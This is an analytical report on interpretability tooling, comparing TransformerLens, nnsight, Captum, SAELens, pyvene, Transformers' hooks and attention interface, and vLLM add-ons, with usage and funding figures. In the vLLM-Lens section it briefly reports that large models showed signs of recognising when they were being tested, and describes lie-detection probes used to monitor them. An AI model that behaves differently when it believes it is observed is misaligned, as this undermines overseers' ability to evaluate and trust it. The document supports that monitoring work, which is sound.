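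Nobody in the discussion of the change mentions TransformerLens or any other interpretability library. Cyrilvallez calls the output options "somewhat niche". A reviewer wanted the model to run without hooks when nobody was recording, because hooks make Python's error reports harder to read. The maintainers did not add the rewrite to version 4 of Transformers, so projects that have not moved to version 5 keep the old behaviour.

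### Recording a router's choice, then forcing it

The recorder does not allow interventions because, like the older code, it returns its values only after the forward pass has ended. An example in Hugging Face's *Monkey patching (experimental feature)* shows how much more work a change requires.

In a mixture-of-experts model, small modules called routers score the experts for each token and pick the best few. Engineers who train a model by reinforcement learning often generate text in one program, such as vLLM, and train on it in another. They want each token to pass through the same experts both times, so they record the router's choices during generation and impose the same choices during training.

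For the recording, the user adds an entry for the router to the recorder's registry while the program is running:

```python
_CAN_RECORD_REGISTRY[str(inner.__class__)] = {
    **existing,
    "selected_experts": OutputRecorder(ReplayableRouter, index=2)}
captured = inner(input_ids=input_ids, output_selected_experts=True)
```

A researcher could record other modules in the same way, but the underscore at the start of the registry's name marks it as private, so its developers may change it without notice.

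To force the choices, the user writes `ReplayableRouter`, a version of the router class that repeats the original calculation but can take its list of experts from outside. The user then registers the class as a replacement, and Transformers builds the model with it. Suppose a router picks two of four experts, and it picked the first and third during generation. By training time, its scores for the four have changed to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The original router would now pick the first and second and weight them 0.57 and 0.43. The replacement keeps the first and third and weights them 0.67 and 0.33, in proportion to their current scores.

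An interpretability researcher could use this class to send a token to an unusual expert and see how the answer changes, but a plain forward hook would do the same with less code. The router is a module that returns its scores, weights and choices in a tuple, so the hook can replace all three without a copy of the router's code.

Transformers' *MoE routing capture and replay recipe* describes a prototype that built recording and replay into the models' code. The developers withdrew this "intrusive" version and published the recipe instead. They did not want to maintain the intervention in every model.

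Replacing classes is risky because a replacement applies to every model the user loads afterwards, until the user clears it. The user can also select classes by a pattern in their names, and a pattern that is too broad can break a model. In BERT, for example, a pattern that matches every class with "Attention" in its name replaces both the module that computes attention and the larger module that contains it. Hugging Face recommends replacing classes only as a last resort.

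### Custom attention functions

Transformers' interface for attention functions allows interventions, including some that module hooks cannot make directly. A change on 26 March 2025 made it easy for users to register their own attention functions (Transformers, *Attention Interface*, 2025). In a supported model, the attention module computes the queries, keys and values, then passes them to the user's chosen function. That function returns the weighted sum for each head and, if available, the attention weights.

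Take the earlier experiment that changed where head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small looks while leaving its values alone. With the interface, it could look like this:

```python
def patched(module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs):
    scores = query @ key.transpose(2, 3) / 8 + attention_mask
    pattern = scores.softmax(dim=-1)
    if module.layer_idx == 9:
        pattern[:, 9] = saved_pattern
    return (pattern @ value).transpose(1, 2), pattern

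AttentionInterface.register("patched", patched)
AttentionMaskInterface.register("patched", eager_mask)
model.set_attn_implementation("patched")
```

The first two lines of the function compute the attention pattern as usual; the 8 is the square root of 64, the head's dimension. The function then overwrites the pattern of head 9 in layer 9 with one that the researcher saved from another sentence. Before the interface existed, researchers had to replace the attention code of each model family. This function needs only small adjustments for other supported models. In Llama, for instance, several heads share keys and values, so the function would have to repeat them.

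TransformerLens still makes the experiment easier, because the researcher can name `hook_pattern` and write only the line that changes it, whereas using the interface requires reproducing the attention calculation correctly.

The second `register` call adds a mask function to match the custom attention function. The attention mask prevents a token from looking at later tokens. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* warns that if the user doesn't register a matching mask function, Transformers passes no mask. A custom function that relies on the mask then lets every token see the ones that follow it. *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions* describes a project where this happened after a minor change to attention, and the model could see the words it was supposed to predict. Python raises no error, and the model's predictions may even seem to improve.

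Hugging Face built the interface mainly to make its own code easier to maintain. Engineers had developed several faster ways to compute attention, and each had required changes throughout a library that supports more than 400 model architectures. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) describes how the developers moved the calculation into interchangeable functions, and also mentions easier experimentation as a benefit. One of the project principles it lists is that all models should expose their hidden states and attention weights, but it doesn't commit to letting users change them.

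### PyTorch and Captum since 2022

PyTorch itself has made hooks somewhat easier to use. Version 2.0, released in March 2023, added an option to pass a module's keyword arguments to its hooks, which a pre-hook on Llama's attention module needs.

FlexAttention, which PyTorch's developers added in version 2.5 in October 2024, gives users access to attention scores before the softmax. The user writes a short function that receives one score, along with the numbers of the head and the two tokens, and returns a new score. PyTorch compiles this into fast code for the graphics card. To stop head 9 from looking at a certain token, the function returns minus infinity for that combination. It can even impose a complete pattern from another run. If $p_j$ is the desired weight on token $j$, the function returns $\log p_j$, and the softmax gives

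$$\frac{e^{\log p_j}}{\sum_k e^{\log p_k}} = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k} = p_j,$$

because the weights add up to 1. FlexAttention is one of the implementations that users can select through Transformers' attention interface. Its developers wanted to spare people from writing a new low-level program for every variant of attention, and interpretability benefits as a side effect.

Captum's most relevant addition is attribution for language models, which arrived with version 0.7 in December 2023. Captum's older methods explain a single number, such as the score of one class in an image classifier. A language model produces a sequence of tokens, so the new tools score each part of a prompt by its effect on the probability of a whole answer. In the simplest version, Captum removes or replaces one part of the prompt at a time. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a prompt $x_{-i}$ without part $i$, the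 score is

$$s_i = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{-i}).$$

Suppose the prompt is "Mary lives in Norway and works as a nurse. At weekends she likes to", and the answer is "ski". If replacing "Norway" lowers the answer's probability from 40% to 10%, "Norway" scores 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. If replacing "nurse" lowers it only to 38%, "nurse" scores 0.05. For longer answers, Captum can also give a separate score for each token of the answer. Other versions of the method use gradients or test combinations of several parts of the prompt.

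These scores show which words in the prompt mattered, but not which layers or heads used them. To find that out, a researcher still needs activation patching or a similar method. Captum has extended its speciality, scoring inputs, to language models. None of the four libraries was designed mainly for scoring prompts, so Captum has taken over little of their work.

### Saving hidden states in vLLM

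Most researchers who read activations with Transformers give up speed to do so. vLLM generates text much faster, partly because it processes tokens from many requests together, but it originally had no supported way to return hidden states. Version 0.18.0, released in 2026, added one. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the developers built the feature for speculative decoding.

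In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This can make generation two to five times as fast. Drafts improve if the small model also receives hidden states from the large one, so engineers need enormous numbers of them to train draft models. Collecting them with Transformers was slow, and small numerical differences between Transformers and vLLM could cause bugs. Engineers could instead modify vLLM's internal code, but their modifications broke whenever vLLM's developers changed that code.

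vLLM could already pass hidden states from a large model to a draft model, and the new feature reuses that route:

1. The user chooses the layers to save, such as 3, 18, 33 and 36 in Qwen3-8B.
2. vLLM runs the model and sends the hidden states of those layers to a dummy draft model.
3. The dummy makes no predictions. It copies the hidden states into the cache where a real draft model would store its keys and values.
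4. A connector, a component that vLLM's users normally employ to move such caches between machines, writes the hidden states to a file. vLLM returns the file's path along with its response.

Hidden states fit in this cache because each one, like a key or value, belongs to a single token and depends only on that token and the ones before it. vLLM's existing code can therefore manage their memory, and nothing changes for people who don't request them.

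The amount of data is the main difficulty. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, and each takes up two bytes. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens and four layers, that makes

$$8{,}192 \times 4 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \approx 268 \text{ million bytes},$$

or 268 megabytes, too much to include in an ordinary response. Saving even one layer for 123 million tokens, the size of SAELens' example training run, would take about a terabyte.

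At launch, vLLM saved hidden states only for the prompt, not the generated answer. It had to finish writing each file before continuing, and the feature worked across several graphics cards only if they were in the same machine. By June 2026, users could include generated tokens, and vLLM wrote the files in the background, according to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*. But users had to switch off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into pieces, even though Schmitt-Ulms had described the design as compatible with it.

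Researchers who combine vLLM with Transformers should also check the last layer. vLLM saves that layer's output before the final normalisation, while Transformers returns a normalised version for some models. A linear probe trained on one version could give wrong answers on the other.

The feature is read-only because the dummy receives the hidden states and never sends anything back. A researcher can use it to train probes or sparse autoencoders, but not to patch or steer. vLLM now lists "offline analysis of model internals" as one of the feature's uses, alongside training draft models.

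### vLLM-Lens and shared batches

vLLM-Lens, an add-on from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, adds interventions to vLLM. Its developers wanted to study models of several hundred billion parameters, because other researchers had found signs in such models, but not in smaller ones, that they recognised when they were being tested. They also wanted to question a model and examine its activations in the same run. Researchers had often generated text with vLLM and then processed it again with Transformers.

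An ordinary hook is awkward in vLLM because one forward pass contains tokens from many requests. Suppose the pass contains three prompts of 5, 3 and 4 tokens. The hook receives the residual stream as a single array of 12 rows, and vLLM records that the requests begin at rows 0, 5 and 8. If only the second user has asked for steering, the vLLM-Lens add-on looks up these positions and adds the steering vector to rows 5 to 7, leaving the other two requests unchanged. On the next pass, each request may contribute only one new token, so vLLM-Lens has to look up the positions again.

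vLLM splits large models across several graphics cards. When the cards share the work within each layer, each holds a copy of the residual stream. vLLM-Lens changes all the copies but saves only one. It compresses the saved activations, moves them to the computer's main memory and returns them with the finished answer.

The developers timed several tools as they generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, and saved one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of nnsight 0.6.3 and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving activations.

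The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which the developers acknowledge. They ran it on the cluster they had optimised vLLM-Lens for, and they did not test nnsight's remote service. A version of nnsight then in development matched vLLM-Lens on one graphics card and was 1.9 times slower on four. The test also measures text generation, which is vLLM's strength. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a single batch, TransformerLens, nnsight and two other libraries took almost the same time on the larger models. Most of vLLM-Lens's advantage therefore probably comes from vLLM itself rather than from a better way of writing interventions. However, the developers expect a larger advantage when different requests in one batch need different interventions.

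They also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing conversations, using models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters:

| Model | Parameters | H100 cards | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 |

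The largest of these models has more than twice as many parameters as Llama-3.1-405B. The test includes no other tool because nnsight's vLLM version ran out of memory on several machines, even with small models. The speed of the larger runs depends on having 16 or 20 expensive graphics cards, so vLLM-Lens mainly helps groups with access to a cluster. NDIF helps people without one, but only with the models it hosts.

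vLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream. It can steer a trillion-parameter model or run a probe on it, but a researcher who wanted to repeat the IOI study on such a model would have to extend the code to separate the attention heads. Its developers recommend nnsight or TransformerLens for more varied experiments.

### IBM's alternative

IBM's *vLLM.hook*, also known as vLLM-Hook, is a similar add-on that covers attention as well as activations. Users write "workers", which attach to the model and record or change values, and "analyzers", which process the results. Its examples are closer to products than to research on how a model works. One monitors attention patterns as a safety check on prompts, another uses attention to rank documents by relevance, and a third steers the model to follow instructions more closely.

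In IBM's comparison, its vLLM-Hook add-on and vLLM's built-in extraction return the same hidden states for a whole prompt, but the built-in method uses more GPU memory, presumably because of the dummy draft model's cache. vLLM-Hook can also save only the last token's hidden states, which are enough for a probe that reads the model's state just before it answers. In Schmitt-Ulms' example, this would reduce the data from 268 megabytes to about 33 kilobytes.

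### How long mainstream software took

The table shows when a specialised library first offered each feature and when mainstream software offered something similar. The lag is approximate where only the year of the first version is known.

| Feature | Specialised library | Mainstream equivalent | Lag | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording many kinds of component | TransformerLens, 2022 | Transformers' output recorder, July 2025 | About 3 years | Changing values; ready-made access to heads and neurons |
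| Changing attention patterns | TransformerLens, 2022 | Transformers' attention interface, March 2025 | 2 to 3 years | A named point to edit without rewriting attention |
| Reading activations from a model on a server | nnsight and NDIF, 2024 | vLLM 0.18.0, 2026 | About 2 years | Changing values; access inside layers |
| Training interventions | pyvene, March 2024 | Adapters 1.0.0, August 2024 | 5 months | Swaps between two inputs, as in DAS |
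| Loading published sparse autoencoders | SAELens, 2024 | Apparently none | – | A common catalogue |

In most cases there is no sign that mainstream developers copied the interpretability libraries, so the lags don't measure how long copying took. Hugging Face wanted less repeated code in its models and an easy way to switch between attention implementations. vLLM's developers needed training data for draft models. These features would probably have arrived at about the same time if TransformerLens and nnsight had never existed.

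Training interventions are the exception. Adapters, the add-on for Transformers, includes LoReFT under its original name, so the method's influence is clear, although PEFT, Hugging Face's own fine-tuning library, does not appear to include it. LoReFT was easier to adopt than most interpretability methods because it is a direct alternative to LoRA for fine-tuning, a task many companies care about.

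Specialised tools have influenced each other more openly. vLLM-Lens's developers thank the nnsight team for inspiration and have planned an interface in the style of Garcon, Anthropic's internal system, which also inspired TransformerLens.

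## How widely the libraries are used and what they cost

Mainstream developers seldom copied the four libraries, so most of the libraries' influence has come through their direct users. These users are hard to count because Python packages don't normally report who runs them. The usual substitutes for a user count are downloads, GitHub stars, dependent projects, and citations.

### Downloads and stars

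Poupart calls Captum the most widely used interpretability library for PyTorch by downloads and GitHub stars. He gives no figures, but counts on several tracking sites support his claim. DepScope's *transformer-lens* lists 19,350 downloads a week for TransformerLens, and DepScope also has pages for the other four libraries. The star counts come from Ecosyste.ms for Captum and pyvene (*mechanistic-interpretability*), SourcePulse for TransformerLens (*TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg*) and nnsight, and Snyk for SAELens (*sae-lens*).

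| Library | Downloads per week | GitHub stars | Date of star count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 108,350 | 5,388 | September 2025 |
| TransformerLens | 19,350 | 2,593 | undated |
| SAELens | 18,241 | 484 | December 2024 |
| nnsight | 6,807 | 626 | undated |
| pyvene | 1,004 | 800 | undated |

The download counts are probably from spring 2026, but they may be some months apart because the dates on DepScope's pages seem to be each library's latest release date. By these counts, Captum had more than twice as many downloads as the other four libraries combined.

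Captum's lead over TransformerLens is smaller in stars than in downloads, and its repository is three years older. Each library has gained an average of 850 to 900 stars a year since its repository was created. Among the smaller libraries, pyvene has more stars than nnsight but only about a seventh of its downloads. Starring a repository takes one click, and people rarely remove the star when they stop using the library.

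Download counts for the same library differ between trackers. Cloudsmith, a software vendor, lists 59,740 downloads a week for Captum. code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, a French government page, lists 228,803 a month, or about 53,000 a week, apparently from around the beginning of 2025. Captum's use may have doubled by 2026, or the sites may count differently. SAELens has grown too much for differences in counting to explain. It had 2,577 downloads a month about two months after its first release, according to Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens*, and its weekly rate has since grown about thirtyfold.

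### What a download measures

Many package downloads are automated. Software teams often test every change to their code on a fresh virtual computer, which installs all the packages again. A project that tests 50 changes a week on four versions of Python could download each package up to 200 times a week, so five such projects could account for pyvene's entire weekly count. PyPI Stats, a site that tracks downloads from the Python Package Index (PyPI), warns that most of these automated installs look the same in the data as installs by people.

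Mirrors, which are complete copies of the index, add further downloads. According to a separate site also called PyPI Stats, active mirrors fetch every new release, so counts jump on release days. Libraries that release often therefore get more of these downloads. DepScope's *sae-lens* lists 239 versions of SAELens, roughly two for every week since it appeared, while DepScope lists 11 versions of Captum. If DepScope's counts include mirrors, they inflate the figure for SAELens much more than the one for Captum.

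Other errors make the counts too low. Python's installer, pip, keeps a copy of each package it downloads, and reinstalling from that copy isn't counted. According to *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, a guide for Python developers, PyPI doesn't display download counts, partly because they would be highly inaccurate.

The download counts for TransformerLens and SAELens also overlap, so adding them would count many people twice. SAELens depends on TransformerLens, so installing SAELens normally installs TransformerLens too. If each of the 18,241 SAELens downloads had triggered a TransformerLens download, only about 1,100 TransformerLens downloads would have come from other sources. The true number is probably higher, since pip often reuses a saved copy instead of downloading a new one.

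### Dependent projects and citations

In a 2025 comment on the funding site Manifund, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote that more than 500 public GitHub repositories relied on TransformerLens. They included code from Meta and several AI safety groups, such as Apollo Research. Cloudsmith lists only 65 projects that depend on Captum.

Ali counted repositories, including code written for a single paper or course, while package trackers usually count only installable packages, which research code rarely becomes. Older package counts found only one or two dependent packages each for nnsight, SAELens and pyvene. Both measures count a tool with hundreds of users the same as an abandoned exercise.

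Citations are an unreliable measure of use, because many researchers use software without citing it and others cite software they haven't used. Captum, nnsight and pyvene have their own papers, but TransformerLens has only a software entry, which Poupart cites as Nanda and Bloom (2022). Searching for "TransformerLens" would probably miss the IOI study, which predates the library's change of name from EasyTransformer, and would also find surveys that describe the library but run no experiments.

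### Captum's other users

According to its project description, Captum is meant for interpretability researchers, people who want to improve their own models, and engineers who run models in products. One of the description's examples is explaining to a user why a service recommended a particular film.

Facebook used Captum internally to understand how its models interpreted profiles and other pages, which mix text, pictures, audio and video, according to its *ELI5 Captum easily interpret AI models* (2021). The French government page lists torch-fastText, a text-classification tool from the national statistics institute's lab, among the projects that depend on Captum.

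Few of these users were choosing between Captum and TransformerLens. An engineer who wants to know which pixels led an image classifier to a wrong answer needs an attribution method, and TransformerLens doesn't run ordinary image classifiers. Captum's lead therefore shows that more people score inputs than patch attention heads, but it is little evidence of which tool researchers choose for patching.

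### Counting tools paper by paper

A better measure would be the share of interpretability papers that use each library. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) could have provided it in their scoping review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, which maps the literature from 2018 to 2026 with an emphasis on the last two years. For each source, they recorded the model's architecture and size, the technique, and whether the code was public, but not the library. They call TransformerLens a "key practical tool" but don't count how many of the papers used it.

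Sawant and Krejčí's selection would have been unsuitable for a comparison with Captum anyway, because they excluded purely surface-level explanations and methods that only perturb a model's inputs. Those exclusions rule out much of what people do with Captum.

A useful count of library use would start with a random sample, from each year, of papers whose experiments read or change a network's activations, including work on images as well as language. Someone would then check which packages each paper's released code imports and whether the main experiments call them. The categories would have to include plain hooks, small helpers such as baukit, and private tools. Researchers who published no code would need to answer a short questionnaire, because leaving them out would probably exclude many users of private tools.

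The sample could be fairly small. If 30% of 184 papers used TransformerLens, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{184}} \approx 0.066,$$

or about 7 percentage points either way. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues already have a list of 184 papers from their survey of model sizes, and someone could go through it again to record the software. That list is not a random sample, however, and it ends in 2024, before many of the changes to these libraries.

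### What beginners learn

TransformerLens is also used in teaching. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, uses programming exercises to teach people who want to work on AI safety. Callum McDougall, who created much of its material, wrote on Manifund that TransformerLens had been "invaluable to the creation of ARENA". In his early guide, *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda recommends McDougall's TransformerLens tutorials. He also advises people who are new to machine learning to work in an online notebook to avoid wasting time on infrastructure.

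By 2025, Nanda was advising beginners to spend no more than a month on the basics, then learn by doing small projects of one to five days each. The basics included programming activation patching and linear probes on a model such as GPT-2 Small, and using a sparse autoencoder without necessarily training one. Losing two days to hooks that change the wrong columns would be a serious setback on this schedule.

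The use of TransformerLens in courses is weak evidence that it makes the field easier to enter, because teachers also have reason to choose the library students will find in other people's code. Graduates then write more code with that library, which gives the next teachers a stronger reason to choose it. Nanda and McDougall were also close to TransformerLens from the start, so their recommendations are not independent assessments.

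Using a common tool can make learning easier. Someone stuck on an ARENA exercise can look at a worked answer, copy code from another project or ask a former student. Most of this help exists because many people use the same tool. If ARENA had adopted baukit at the beginning, people would probably have written similar tutorials and answers for it.

A trial could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning beginners to TransformerLens, nnsight or hooks with a short helper file, and giving all three groups equally good teaching material. The researchers would time how long each group took to patch the heads in the IOI circuit and count the errors that produced wrong results without a warning. They would then ask everyone to repeat the experiment on a model from an unfamiliar family. TransformerLens would probably do well on the IOI task, where its separate dimension for heads prevents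 a common mistake. Its advantage might be very small on a task that only steers whole layers.

### Grants and maintenance

In 2025, Bryce Meyer, then the maintainer of TransformerLens, asked donors on Manifund for money to build what became `TransformerBridge`. He requested $10,000 for two months of his work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have let him manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year.

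The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for NDIF in 2024, 300 times Meyer's full funding goal. The grant also has to cover running NDIF's cluster, whereas Meyer needed only a salary.

Grants cover only part of the labour. SAELens had 50 contributors by December 2024, while Captum has had 125 and pyvene 17. Many of these people were presumably volunteers or worked on the code as part of another job. When maintainers run short of time, they tend to neglect tests and less popular features. Poupart reports that tests cover 93% of Captum's code and 75% of TransformerLens's. Captum's developers have retired Captum Insights, a web interface that displayed attributions for images and text.

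As a rough estimate, at $50 per hour of a researcher's time, Meyer's $30,000 would be justified if it saved 600 hours, or an average of 72 minutes for each of the 500 repositories that Ali counted. The redesign could plausibly save that much time for anyone who needs a model that the old version didn't support, but many of the 500 projects were already finished and gained nothing from it.

At the same rate, NDIF's grant would pay for 180,000 hours of work. That is more than 5,600 hours, or almost three years of full-time work, for each of the 32 papers that NDIF listed in April 2026. This comparison is unfair to NDIF, because the grant also pays for computing that researchers would otherwise have to rent, and more papers will follow. Still, saving people a few lines of code can't justify the expense. The justification has to come from the cost of the hardware NDIF replaces and from studies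 of large models that nobody would otherwise have done.

### Why users are the wrong unit

Counterfactual value is what a library added beyond what researchers would have done without it. Measured in hours of research, it is roughly

$$V = nh + mp - c.$$

Here $n$ is the number of projects that would have happened without the library, and $h$ is the average number of hours the library saved on each. The library also made $m$ further projects possible, each worth $p$ hours more than what the same people would have done instead. The last term, $c$, is the time spent on maintenance.

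The following numbers are made up for illustration. Library A has thousands of users, but each could have used another tool with an extra hour of work. Library B has far fewer users, but they had no good alternative. The last column shows the same library again, supposing a simple helper package already did most of what library B does.

| | Library A | Library B | Library B, with a helper available |
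|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that would have happened anyway ($n$) | 5,000 | 200 | 208 |
| Hours saved on each ($h$) | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Projects that would not have happened ($m$) | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Added value of each, in hours ($p$) | – | 400 | 400 |
| Hours of maintenance ($c$) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Counterfactual value ($V$) | 3,000 | 6,000 | −160 |

Library B is worth twice as much as library A, though about a twenty-fourth as many projects use it. If a helper is available, the same 210 projects use library B, but it is no longer worth the time its maintainers put in. Its downloads, stars and citations could be the same with or without the helper.

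The result also depends on how long it would have taken someone else to release an equally good library. If it would have taken two years, only the projects from those two years count towards $n$ and $m$. For real libraries, $m$ is the hardest quantity to estimate because abandoned experiments rarely appear in papers. One could ask researchers, soon after they finish a project, which tool they would otherwise have used and whether they would have attempted the project at all.
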